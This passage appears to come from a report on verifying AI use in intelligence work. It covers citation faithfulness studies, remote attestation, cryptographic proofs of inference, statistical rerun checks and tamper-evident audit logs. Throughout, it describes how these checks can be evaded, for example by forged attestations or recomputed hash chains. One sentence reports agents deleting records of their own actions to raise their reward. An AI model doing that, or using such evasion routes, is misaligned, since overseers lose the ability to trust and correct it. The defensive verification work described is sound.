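van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with eight billion weights. They gave it simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other to see which parts made a citation appear. One strong influence was a name, such as "Uganda", occurring in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive influences.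 Strengthening the parts involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were right. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by a process that runs alongside answering. That would explain how a citation could look like a record of the model's reading without being one.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied the altered-date test on a larger scale in *Cited but Unused*. They asked six open models 800 questions each, found a number (usually a date) that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. The share of claims that kept the original number ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion weights, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models therefore drew a minority of the claims from memory, but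 the four larger models still attached citations to 89–100% of those claims.

These rates depend on the size of the change. For the largest Qwen model, moving dates by two to five years gave a rate of 8.5%, while moving them by more than a century gave 17.6%. A model may also use a passage and still reject an absurd date in it. An earlier version of the test gave rates about twice as high, because it left the true dates in the passages' titles.

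In a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false number along with the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. An analyst would want to see such a warning. The objections also mean that more capable models may notice the test, so their behaviour in it could be a poor guide to how they ordinarily behave. Abbas and colleagues did not test frontier models. The problem grew with model size within the Qwen family, which suggests that it may not disappear as models improve, but results at 14 billion weights are not a sound basis for extrapolating to frontier models.

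Abbas and colleagues tested the usual automatic check for support, in which a second model judges whether a passage implies a claim. It did no better than chance at finding the claims that came from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. The argument is good for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually match. In their experiment, however, the cited passage contained a different number from the claim, which a careful checker should have detected, so the result also reflects a weak checker.

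Comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the documents worked better, but it mainly revealed what the model already knew. Of 220 claims that one model could have produced without the documents, 191 still followed the documents when those were altered. At best, 45% of the citations this method flagged were for claims from memory, so an analyst would spend more than half the time checking sound citations.

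Removing documents one at a time takes a lot of computation. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tested a three-billion-weight Qwen model on 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one document. The model answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations scored 71.6% for matching the documents that human annotators had marked as necessary. With ten documents per question, the removal test needs eleven runs, so Faizan and Alharthi tried it only on selected examples. In one, removing a cited document had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output. This example is weak evidence because the method labels about half the documents influential in every case and counts a change of wording as a change in the answer.

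There is better evidence that uncited documents matter. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok against the pages that each had retrieved. For between 14% and 53% of all claims, depending on the system and setting, the support came from pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. The method matches content and doesn't test whether a page influenced the answer, but an inspector who opened only the cited pages would miss the evidence for many claims. An agency should therefore keep everything the system retrieved.

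### How often the cited document backs the claim

Support is easier to measure than faithfulness, and recent systems still cite sources that don't fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers and trials that three open models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1) gave in answer to biomedical research questions. The cited work fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and didn't support it in 15.9%. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%, so the exact rate depends on the judge. These were open research questions, which are harder to answer than simple factual ones.

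Commercial research tools have done better on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It warns that such scores can be too high because they assume the cited pages exist, and reports that 3–13% of the web addresses were fabricated. A system that can cite only numbered passages from its own archive largely avoids this problem, since software can reject any number that doesn't match a passage.

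NSA researchers built a display to help analysts check whether a summary's sources support it. Software extracts the claims from the summary and from its source documents, then compares them. It marks direct matches in green, matches in meaning in purple, and claims it can't trace to a source in yellow. For the warehouse answer, the claim about the lorries should appear in yellow. The claim about 1998 would appear in green because the sources contain it, but the display can't show whether the model took it from them.

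None of these experiments used classified reporting. The 2026 review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found that most papers in its field stop at drafting a report and never establish whether it would qualify as verified intelligence.

### What a correct citation leaves out

A claim can be out of date even when its citation is both supported and faithful. A January report that missiles were in the warehouse may have been right then but may no longer be. Directive 206 instructs analysts to describe the source when its information is much older than its publication date. However, a system that ranks passages by similarity to the question does not account for age unless its designers add a rule for it. The strike on a school at Minab involved an outdated target record.

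Circular reporting is harder to spot. Suppose three of the six reports come from an allied service, a military attaché and a newspaper, and all three go back to the same informant. The answer cites all three, and each supports the claim, so the claim appears to have independent confirmation. As with the two reports about missile crates, removing one wouldn't change the answer. The NSA's retrieval system removed redundant passages, but software that compares text won't necessarily recognise one informant behind three different accounts. Someone has to trace each report to its origin, as the rule about citing the most original source requires. If the allied service won't identify its informants, the analyst may be unable to do so.

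Directive 203 requires analysts to draw on all relevant information and acknowledge significant contrary evidence, but a retrieval system gives the model only the few passages that best match the question. If an analyst asks whether the warehouse "still stores missiles", the system will favour reports that mention missiles, and a report that the building's roof has collapsed may rank too low to reach the prompt. Neither the citations nor the log would show the omission. The analyst can partly guard against this by also searching for evidence that the warehouse is empty.

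Even when the system retrieves a conflicting report, the answer may leave the conflict out. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research tools should link every important claim to specific evidence and record how each source bears on it, including sources that contradict it. The W3C provenance format can record that a model used a report, but this more detailed link would also show how the report bears on the claim. In the warehouse case, a supervisor could then see that four reports support "likely", one contradicts it and one is irrelevant.

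A model may have written the cited source. If an AI-written assessment containing an error enters the archive, a second model can retrieve it and repeat the error with a citation that fully supports it. A "machine-generated" label helps only if it stays with the text. When software splits a document into ten-sentence passages, a label on the front page will be missing from nearly all of them unless the software copies it to each one.

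The same thing can happen within a single answer when one AI agent summarises web pages and another writes the report from those summaries. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes to particular agents and tries giving the writing agent the original snippets instead of the summaries. An agency could apply the same principle to its archive by having the system trace each AI-written passage back to the reports it is based on and cite those.

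### Signed credentials for images

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a picture or video. The camera or editing program lists details such as the device, the time, the edits and any use of generative AI, then hashes and signs the result so that anyone who receives the file can check it.

Valid credentials on a photograph of crates outside the warehouse could show that a particular camera signed the picture and that nobody has altered it since. They couldn't show what was in the crates, or whether someone had staged the scene or photographed a fake image on a screen. The stated time and place are only as reliable as the device that supplied them.

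Many websites and messaging services strip the credential from uploaded pictures, and older cameras never create one. A missing credential is therefore poor evidence of forgery, and an agency will have to assess many collected images without one.

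## Proving which software and model ran

If the supplier runs the warehouse model on its own servers, a signed release can't show the agency which weights those servers loaded on the day of the query. To provide evidence of what ran, the processor can sign a record of the software it loaded, the supplier can compute a mathematical proof to go with the answer, or someone with a copy of the model can rerun it and compare the results.

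### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the computer's operator can't read or alter through software. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys it never gives to the operating system or the cloud company. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Intel, AMD and Amazon offer versions that protect a whole virtual machine, which is large enough to hold a language model.

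Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside. For the warehouse query it would go as follows:

1. The agency's software sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server can't pass off an old reply as a new one.
2. The processor has already measured the software in the protected machine. As the machine started, it computed a cryptographic hash of the firmware and of the image containing the operating system and the program that serves the model.
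3. The processor puts the random number and the measurements together and signs them with a secret key that nobody can extract through software. A chain of certificates links the key to the processor's maker.
4. The agency's software checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.

If anyone had altered the serving program, the comparison would fail. But a hash is useful only if the agency knows which program it belongs to. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the program and compute the expected hash. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system this way and compare it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for Apple's phones and laptops.

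### Adding the GPU, the weights and the answer

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts all data sent between it and the main processor or other GPUs. The agency then checks two signed reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation passes.

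The start-up measurement usually leaves out the weights, because the serving program loads them later. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to cover them even when they are proprietary. The serving program is open source, and as it loads the weights, it computes their hash and adds it to the evidence. The agency can trust this hash because it has checked the program that computed it, so a flaw in that program would also undermine the hash.

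*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends the evidence to each answer. The system hashes the weights once at start-up and hashes each input before the model runs. It then signs a statement that ties both to the standing instructions and the output. Evidence of this kind for the warehouse query might contain:

```
nonce          the agency's random number
software       hash of the start-up image
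gpu            NVIDIA's signed report on the GPU
weights        hash of the warehouse model
instructions   hash of the standing instructions
prompt         hash of the question and the six reports
answer         hash of "likely" and its supporting paragraph
signature      made with the processor's key
```

The evidence contains hashes instead of text, so the agency could show it to someone who isn't cleared to read the six reports. But hashing protects very short texts poorly. If the answer had been the single word "likely", an outsider could hash that word and see that the hashes matched. Adding a random string before hashing prevents this.

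Suppose every check succeeds, and the hardware and the serving program are sound. The inspector can then conclude that a genuine processor ran the expected program, that the program loaded weights with this hash, and that it returned exactly this answer to exactly this prompt. Several things remain open:

- The six reports may be false or out of date, and the search may have missed a better one. If the search ran outside the protected machine, the evidence covers only what arrived.
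- The weights may be unsound. A model that someone poisoned during training has a hash like any other.
- The evidence does not show which report, or which part of the training, led to "likely".
- It also doesn't show whether the analyst copied the answer correctly into the assessment.

Schnabl and colleagues describe a protocol that offers a partial check on the weights. A supplier loads its weights into a protected machine and an auditor loads a test, and neither can see the other's material. The machine runs the test and signs a record that links the hash of the weights to the score. Later answers carry the same hash, so a user can tell that they came from the model that was tested. An agency could use this to test a supplier's model on questions too sensitive to show the supplier. *Attestable Audit* gives the example of a test for resistance to hidden instructions in documents, which would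 be relevant to an archive that an adversary can write to. A good score wouldn't rule out a hidden behaviour that the test doesn't trigger.

### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It ran a compressed eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with a processor outside an enclave. On a general-knowledge test, the enclave's model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed model 58.9%, a gap partly caused by the compression.

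Confidential GPUs have removed most of this penalty. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same NVIDIA B200 machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput, while standard software set-ups lost 30–40%.

Most of the difference came from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long when the software sent them one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation or test whether the protection works, but on these figures speed is no longer a strong reason for an agency to go without it.

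### When attested services fail

Companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell attested access to language models, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing something similar. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two security failures at such companies that became known the same month.

Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A client that required valid attestation before sending a prompt should have been safe from this, provided the check covered the server that received the prompt.

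The failure at NEAR AI is more troubling for an inspector. An attacker used flaws in the company's software to run malicious code inside the protected environment between 6 and 8 November. The start-up measurement would normally still match, because the machine loaded the expected program and the attacker subverted it afterwards. An outside company, teemoon, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI used since July. Its reviewers noticed that some control functions needed no password, but missed the two flaws that the attacker combined to reach them and run code.

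Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software underlying these services. Volunteers have done most of the other checking, and four of their reviews, including Miller's own, missed a separate weakness in Venice's encryption. An agency that accepts a matching hash also relies on whoever reviewed the program.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server defeat these protections. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail also affects the latest Intel and AMD products, and it breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation because that depends on the main processor's protected machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum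 research forum, the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The makers have not treated this as a fault to repair. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that the product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware update, according to the forum post. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's declared threat model for its H100 GPU also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

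Attestation can still expose a remote intruder or an administrator who swaps the model without touching the hardware. It is much weaker evidence against someone with physical access to the hardware. If the supplier hosts the warehouse model, the party under scrutiny has that access, and could in principle serve a cheaper model and forge evidence that the expensive one ran.

A buyer can reduce the risk by limiting which machines it accepts evidence from. Intel points out that owners can show which machines they control, and therefore protect, by identifying the certificates those machines present during attestation. An agency could list the certificates of servers in its own guarded rooms and reject evidence from any other machine, even if the signature looked genuine.

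### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that the committed model produces that output from the given prompt. The agency can check the proof without having the weights, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about them.

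Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Suppose the supplier multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the result is *C*. Doing the multiplication again the ordinary way takes a billion steps. The agency can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and check whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes three million steps, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying such tables. Practical systems use more elaborate random checks and make the supplier commit to its intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, so it can't tailor a false result to pass.

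These proofs work with whole numbers, but models normally run on decimals, whose variable rounding makes exact replay difficult. Most systems therefore prove that a whole-number version of the model ran, and this version sometimes produces different words from the original.

The time needed to prove a model's inference has fallen quickly. The earlier system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference of a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that one H100 GPU produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second. Before FlashProve, the one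 known proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. Proving with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

A FlashProve proof covers less than those figures might suggest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, explains that FlashProve by default checks one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether each was the top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still verifies as a shorter reply. In the warehouse answer, a supplier or an intruder could remove a final sentence saying that one report contradicted the rest, and the remaining text would still pass.

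Solberg's own system proves the whole reply, including the random draws and the point where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. For this model, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running it, depending on the length and number of texts. Checking takes 19 seconds and requires a proof of about 135 MiB.

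Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits open models better than a supplier's secret one. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picks the same top word as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. This may affect usefulness less than one would expect from that figure, since the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

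An agency would have to use the whole-number version for its real work, because a proof about that version doesn't cover answers from the original. At six cents a request, the agency could afford to prove every answer that reaches an assessment. It could instead save the prompts and random seeds and ask for proofs only when an inspector has a question, because the whole-number version always gives the same output for the same prompt and seed.

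Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove answers from the model as it normally runs. The supplier records the computation, and the proof checks randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, *k* random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

If half the work is wrong, the chance that all 105 checks miss it is one in 2^105. Even if a cheat could try 2^64 times, as Song assumes, the chance of success would be less than one in a trillion. But with σ at its default of one half, a supplier can skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the words, and pass every time. That may be acceptable for catching a company that saves money with a cheaper model, but it's a poor safeguard against someone who wants to change one word, such as "unlikely" to "likely". The method is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model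 with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

### Statistical checks

A verifier with its own copy of the model can run it again. Rounding differences mean the results rarely match exactly, so the verifier has to decide whether rounding alone explains a mismatch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of making that judgement.

In an existing method called TOPLOC, the supplier saves a fingerprint with each answer, made from the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision. More fundamentally, a dishonest supplier could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it to produce the fingerprint, and pass,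 because fingerprints don't show whether the model generated the text or only processed it.

Token-DiFR, their own method, checks the choice of words. Many systems sample by giving each possible next word a score, adding a random number to it and taking the word with the highest total. If the supplier and verifier use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers. The total for word *i* is

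*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ is the random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. The verifier subtracts the total for the supplier's word from the total for the word it would have chosen itself. If both chose the same word, the gap is zero.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 3.50 for "likely" and 3.49 for "unclear", but the supplier's answer contains "unclear". The gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. A gap of 2 would be suspicious, but one word is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many words. With honest suppliers, more than 98% of words match exactly.

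Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They scored it by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation of honest from faulty set-ups and 0.5 means guesswork, and focused on performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Token-DiFR detected weights compressed to four bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of the model's working memory, which is subtler, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the 30-billion-weight model, the basic version could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier's equipment matched the supplier's, but not when the honest comparison included different types of GPU.

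Activation-DiFR improves on the fingerprint approach by compressing the model's internal values into a few random combinations. It detected four-bit weights from two tokens, and in the hardest test it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy that TOPLOC reached with 32. Like the earlier approach, it cannot show who chose the words.

The number of tokens affects what an inspector can conclude. A one-paragraph warehouse answer might contain 150 tokens, too few for the Token-DiFR results above to apply. The agency would have to pool it with other answers. It could then say that the service ran correctly over some period, but not that it did so for this query. Activation-DiFR could test the one answer if the supplier had saved fingerprints at the time. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agency that checked 1,000 correctly run batches would have to investigate about ten of them.

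Model equality testing needs less cooperation from the supplier. The verifier collects answers from the supplier's service and from a trusted copy, then tests whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. The test needs no seed or fingerprints, so it works on a closed service if the verifier can obtain a trusted set of answers. But many different texts can fit the same distribution, which gives a dishonest supplier more room to change the output undetected. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a simpler statistical check based on how probable the words were. When they adjusted the temperature of a compressed model, the check did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

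| Method | What a pass supports | What the verifier needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The expected program and weights produced this answer, if the hardware and program are sound | Expected hashes and the makers' certificates | About 1–3% of throughput when well configured (Asad and Grunseid) |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed whole-number model produces this output, within the limits of what the proof covers | The commitment, prompt, answer and proof | 41–95 times normal computing time (Solberg; Constantin) |
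| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The right model processed this text | The weights, the text and saved fingerprints | Storage, plus one pass through the model |
| Token-DiFR | A batch of text fits the expected model and settings | The weights, prompts and random seeds | One pass through the model |
| Model equality testing | A set of answers resembles the trusted model's | Answers from a trusted copy | Extra queries |

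Song points out that customers of a closed service cannot use fingerprints or same-seed reruns, because they have neither the model's weights nor the full prompt, including its hidden instructions. An intelligence agency may be better placed because it can make access a condition of the contract.

### A supplier's model on a classified network

Suppose the agency installs the supplier's model on its own classified network. The supplier still wants to keep the weights secret, so it delivers them encrypted, and they can be decrypted only inside a protected machine whose attestation the supplier accepts. Because the agency owns the servers, it has little reason to fear that the supplier will physically tamper with them. Physical attacks now threaten the supplier, since the agency's staff, or a spy among them, could try to extract the weights. The supplier would have to rely on the agency's guards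 and the contract for protection against such attacks.

The agency's main problem is getting an expected hash it can trust. If the supplier provides both the software and the hash, a match proves only that the servers are running what the supplier shipped. The agency should record the hashes of the program and weights that its own testers examined, and compare every later attestation with those. To know what the program does, it also needs the source code or a reviewer who has seen it. Each update changes the hash, so someone must have the authority to approve the new value and decide how much testing the update needs. If the operators who install updates can also change the list of expected values, they can make any software pass the check.

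Miller describes public logs of attestations on the open internet and outsiders who compare them with published code. A classified network has neither. Staff would have to bring in the chip makers' certificates and lists of withdrawn keys by an approved route, and a compromised machine could pass the check if those lists were out of date. Only people with access to the network could check the evidence, unless the agency exported the hashes. If it did, oversight committee staff could check the signature and confirm that the weights were an approved version, but they would still depend on a cleared person to confirm which reports the prompt's hash represents.

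A cryptographic proof would make such outsiders more independent. Constantin writes that evaluators could use one to confirm they are testing the model a company actually serves, and regulators could use one to check that a company's chips run approved models. A committee with the commitment to the approved weights could check the warehouse model in the same way, without receiving the weights or trusting the agency's servers. But it would need the prompt and the answer, which the agency is least willing to share.

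If an inspector sends the server a new random number two months after the warehouse query, the reply will describe the software running on the day of the inspection. The system therefore has to request the attestation when the analyst asks the question, using a random number from a machine that the operators don't control, and store the attestation with the prompt and the answer. The agency must also keep the list of expected hashes from that time. Without it, the inspector can verify the signature but can't match the signed hash to a model.

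## Logs of prompts, outputs and approvals

Evidence from a protected machine is mostly hashes, which an inspector can compare but not read. An output audit log keeps the underlying text. It records what the analyst asked, what the model received and returned, and what people then did with the answer.

### What an entry needs

An invented entry for the warehouse query might look like this:

| Field | Warehouse query |
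|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48,211; 12 May 2026, 14:20:07 |
| User | Analyst A-417 |
| Model version | Warehouse model 1.3, with the hash of its weights |
| Serving set-up | Build of the serving program; type and number of GPUs |
| Standing instructions | Version 7, in full |
| Prompt | "Does the warehouse still store missiles?" |
| Tool calls | One archive search, with its exact wording and the date of the index |
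| Retrieved passages | Text of the six reports, in the order the model received them |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; random seed 90125; limit of 400 tokens |
| Output | "Likely", with a paragraph of five cited claims |
| Edits | Analyst deleted the claim that no lorries have left since March |
| Reviewer | Supervisor S-22 opened the draft at 15:02:10 and approved it at 15:02:52 |
| Decision | Released to the commander in an assessment at 16:30 |

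These things happen at different times, so in practice the software writes several smaller records and joins them by shared identifiers. Nakrani (2026) describes AuditWeave, a small open-source library with six types of record: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation (a person's sign-off). Each record links to the earlier ones it builds on. An inspector can start from the supervisor's sign-off and follow the links back through the answer and the search to the six reports.

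A log can have an entry for every action and still be useless if the entries are too short. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An inspector would know that the system searched the archive on 12 May, but not what it searched for or found.

### What agents add

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If the analyst had told an agent to watch the port for a week, it might have searched the archive forty times, ordered satellite pictures, passed documents to a second agent for translation and emailed a warning. A log of only the opening prompt and the final answer would record very little of this.

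Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every step. If the agent ordered a picture of the warehouse, they would contain:

- **Intent:** the request the model proposed, such as a picture of the port on 14 May.
- **Policy check:** which rules the software applied, in which version, and whether they allowed the request.
- **Human approval:** who approved it, when, and what the screen showed them.
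- **Execution:** the exact request that the software sent.
- **Effects:** the picture or error message that came back.
- **Context:** the documents and earlier results the agent had taken in.
- **Code:** hashes of the agent program and its tools.
- **Delegation:** which person or agent assigned the task, and with what authority.

Recording what the model proposed separately from what the software did helps to locate a fault. If the model proposed 14 May and the software requested 4 May, the error lies in the software. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some suppliers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it.

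Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and then tried to find them. A text search for the safety check on one harmful action returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned just the correct entry. They compared their recorder with plain text logs, and a mature commercial system might have done better than those logs. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

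### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the entries before it:

1. The recorder writes entry 1 and computes its hash, *h*₁.
2. It puts *h*₁ into entry 2, then computes *h*₂ from the whole of entry 2, including *h*₁.
3. It carries on in the same way, so that *h*ₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
4. To check the log, an inspector recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one.

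If someone changes "likely" to "unlikely" in entry 48,211, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 48,212. Updating that copy to match changes the hash of entry 48,212, which breaks the match with entry 48,213, and so on to the end of the log.

A chained log relies on each entry to reveal changes to the one before it, so the chain alone cannot detect a change to the last entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed both changes at the end of the log.

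A more serious weakness is that anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recompute every later hash in seconds. Nakrani acknowledges this. The remedy is to keep a recent hash where the log's operators can't reach it. If the agency's inspector general received the latest hash every evening, operators could still rewrite the current day's entries undetected, but not those from previous days.

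### How a Merkle tree proves that one entry belongs

An inspector who holds only the latest hash needs the whole log to check a single entry against it. Merkle trees, which *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) dates to 1988, make the proof much shorter. With four entries, it works as follows:

1. The recorder hashes each entry, which gives A, B, C and D.
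2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: AB = H(A ‖ B) and CD = H(C ‖ D).
3. It hashes those two together. The result, H(AB ‖ CD), is the root, and the inspector keeps a copy.
4. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the agency hands over that entry with D and AB.
5. The inspector hashes the entry to get C, combines it with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the root.

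In a log of four entries, proving that one entry belongs takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The agency could prove that the warehouse entry belongs to the log without showing the inspector any of the other entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure and protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

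### Overhead and tampering tests

AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. That is 93 times as long, but a model typically takes thousands of times longer than either to produce an answer. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, and tracing a conclusion back through all 100,000 took 0.11 seconds.

Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change. As Nakrani says, the design guarantees this result, so the trials mainly show that the program has no obvious bugs. They don't cover an intruder who recomputes the chain.

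Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, with its added Merkle tree, detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. It takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each event, so a million events would fill about half a gigabyte, not counting the text of any reports.

The tree can't reveal that an operator is showing different inspectors different versions of the log, because each version is consistent with itself. To catch this, the inspectors have to compare their copies with a root that someone outside published or stored earlier. The recorder can post its roots to a public blockchain for about $2.30 per 100,000 events, which Bindschaedler and colleagues consider worthwhile when the parties can't agree on a neutral custodian. For a purely internal audit, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

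*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reference architecture that covers more of a model's life cycle. Small pieces of code attached to training and serving software send events to a hash-chained file. Managers enter approvals and waivers in the same file, with their reasons. A stricter profile could reject any release that has no approval on record. The paper provides a working library and describes its overhead as modest, but gives no timings. This is typical of the field, where Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. None of these three projects tested whether real investigators reach better conclusions with the logs.

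### Events that nobody logged

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) notes that a chain has no gap where an entry was never written. The analyst might, for example, ask about the warehouse five times and get "unclear" four times before getting "likely". If the first four queries went through a test terminal with logging switched off, the log would contain only the fifth query and its answer, and every hash would match.

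Logs also lose events by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes widely used software that holds its decision logs in memory and discards the oldest when the memory is full. Another system allows an agent's action first and writes the record afterwards, so a crash in between leaves the action unrecorded. Theodoro also cites a study in which agents deleted records of their own actions, sometimes unprompted, when doing so raised their reward.

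One solution is to block the system from acting until the log has stored a record. The agency would then lose the use of its model whenever the log failed. An analyst with a week to write an assessment could accept that more easily than a targeting cell with minutes to decide.

A second, independent record can reveal missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a company whose agent sends emails. The agent writes its own log, but every external email must also pass through a mail gateway that keeps a separate one. An auditor can check each log for external emails missing from the other. The agency could similarly compare its model log with its register of published assessments. This wouldn't catch an analyst who retyped an answer without declaring it, or the four discarded queries, which left nothing in any published assessment.

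Statisticians can estimate how many events are missing from all of several incomplete logs, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log contains 80 of an agent's actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 48 of the 80 actions in the first, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all the agent's actions, the agent took about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 actions. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

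Theodoro tested a version of this method on agents' recorded sessions while shutting down parts of the logging system. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs were excluded because of problems with their records, and if they all count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% target set in advance. The method also depended on a record of what the agent had changed by the end of the run. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

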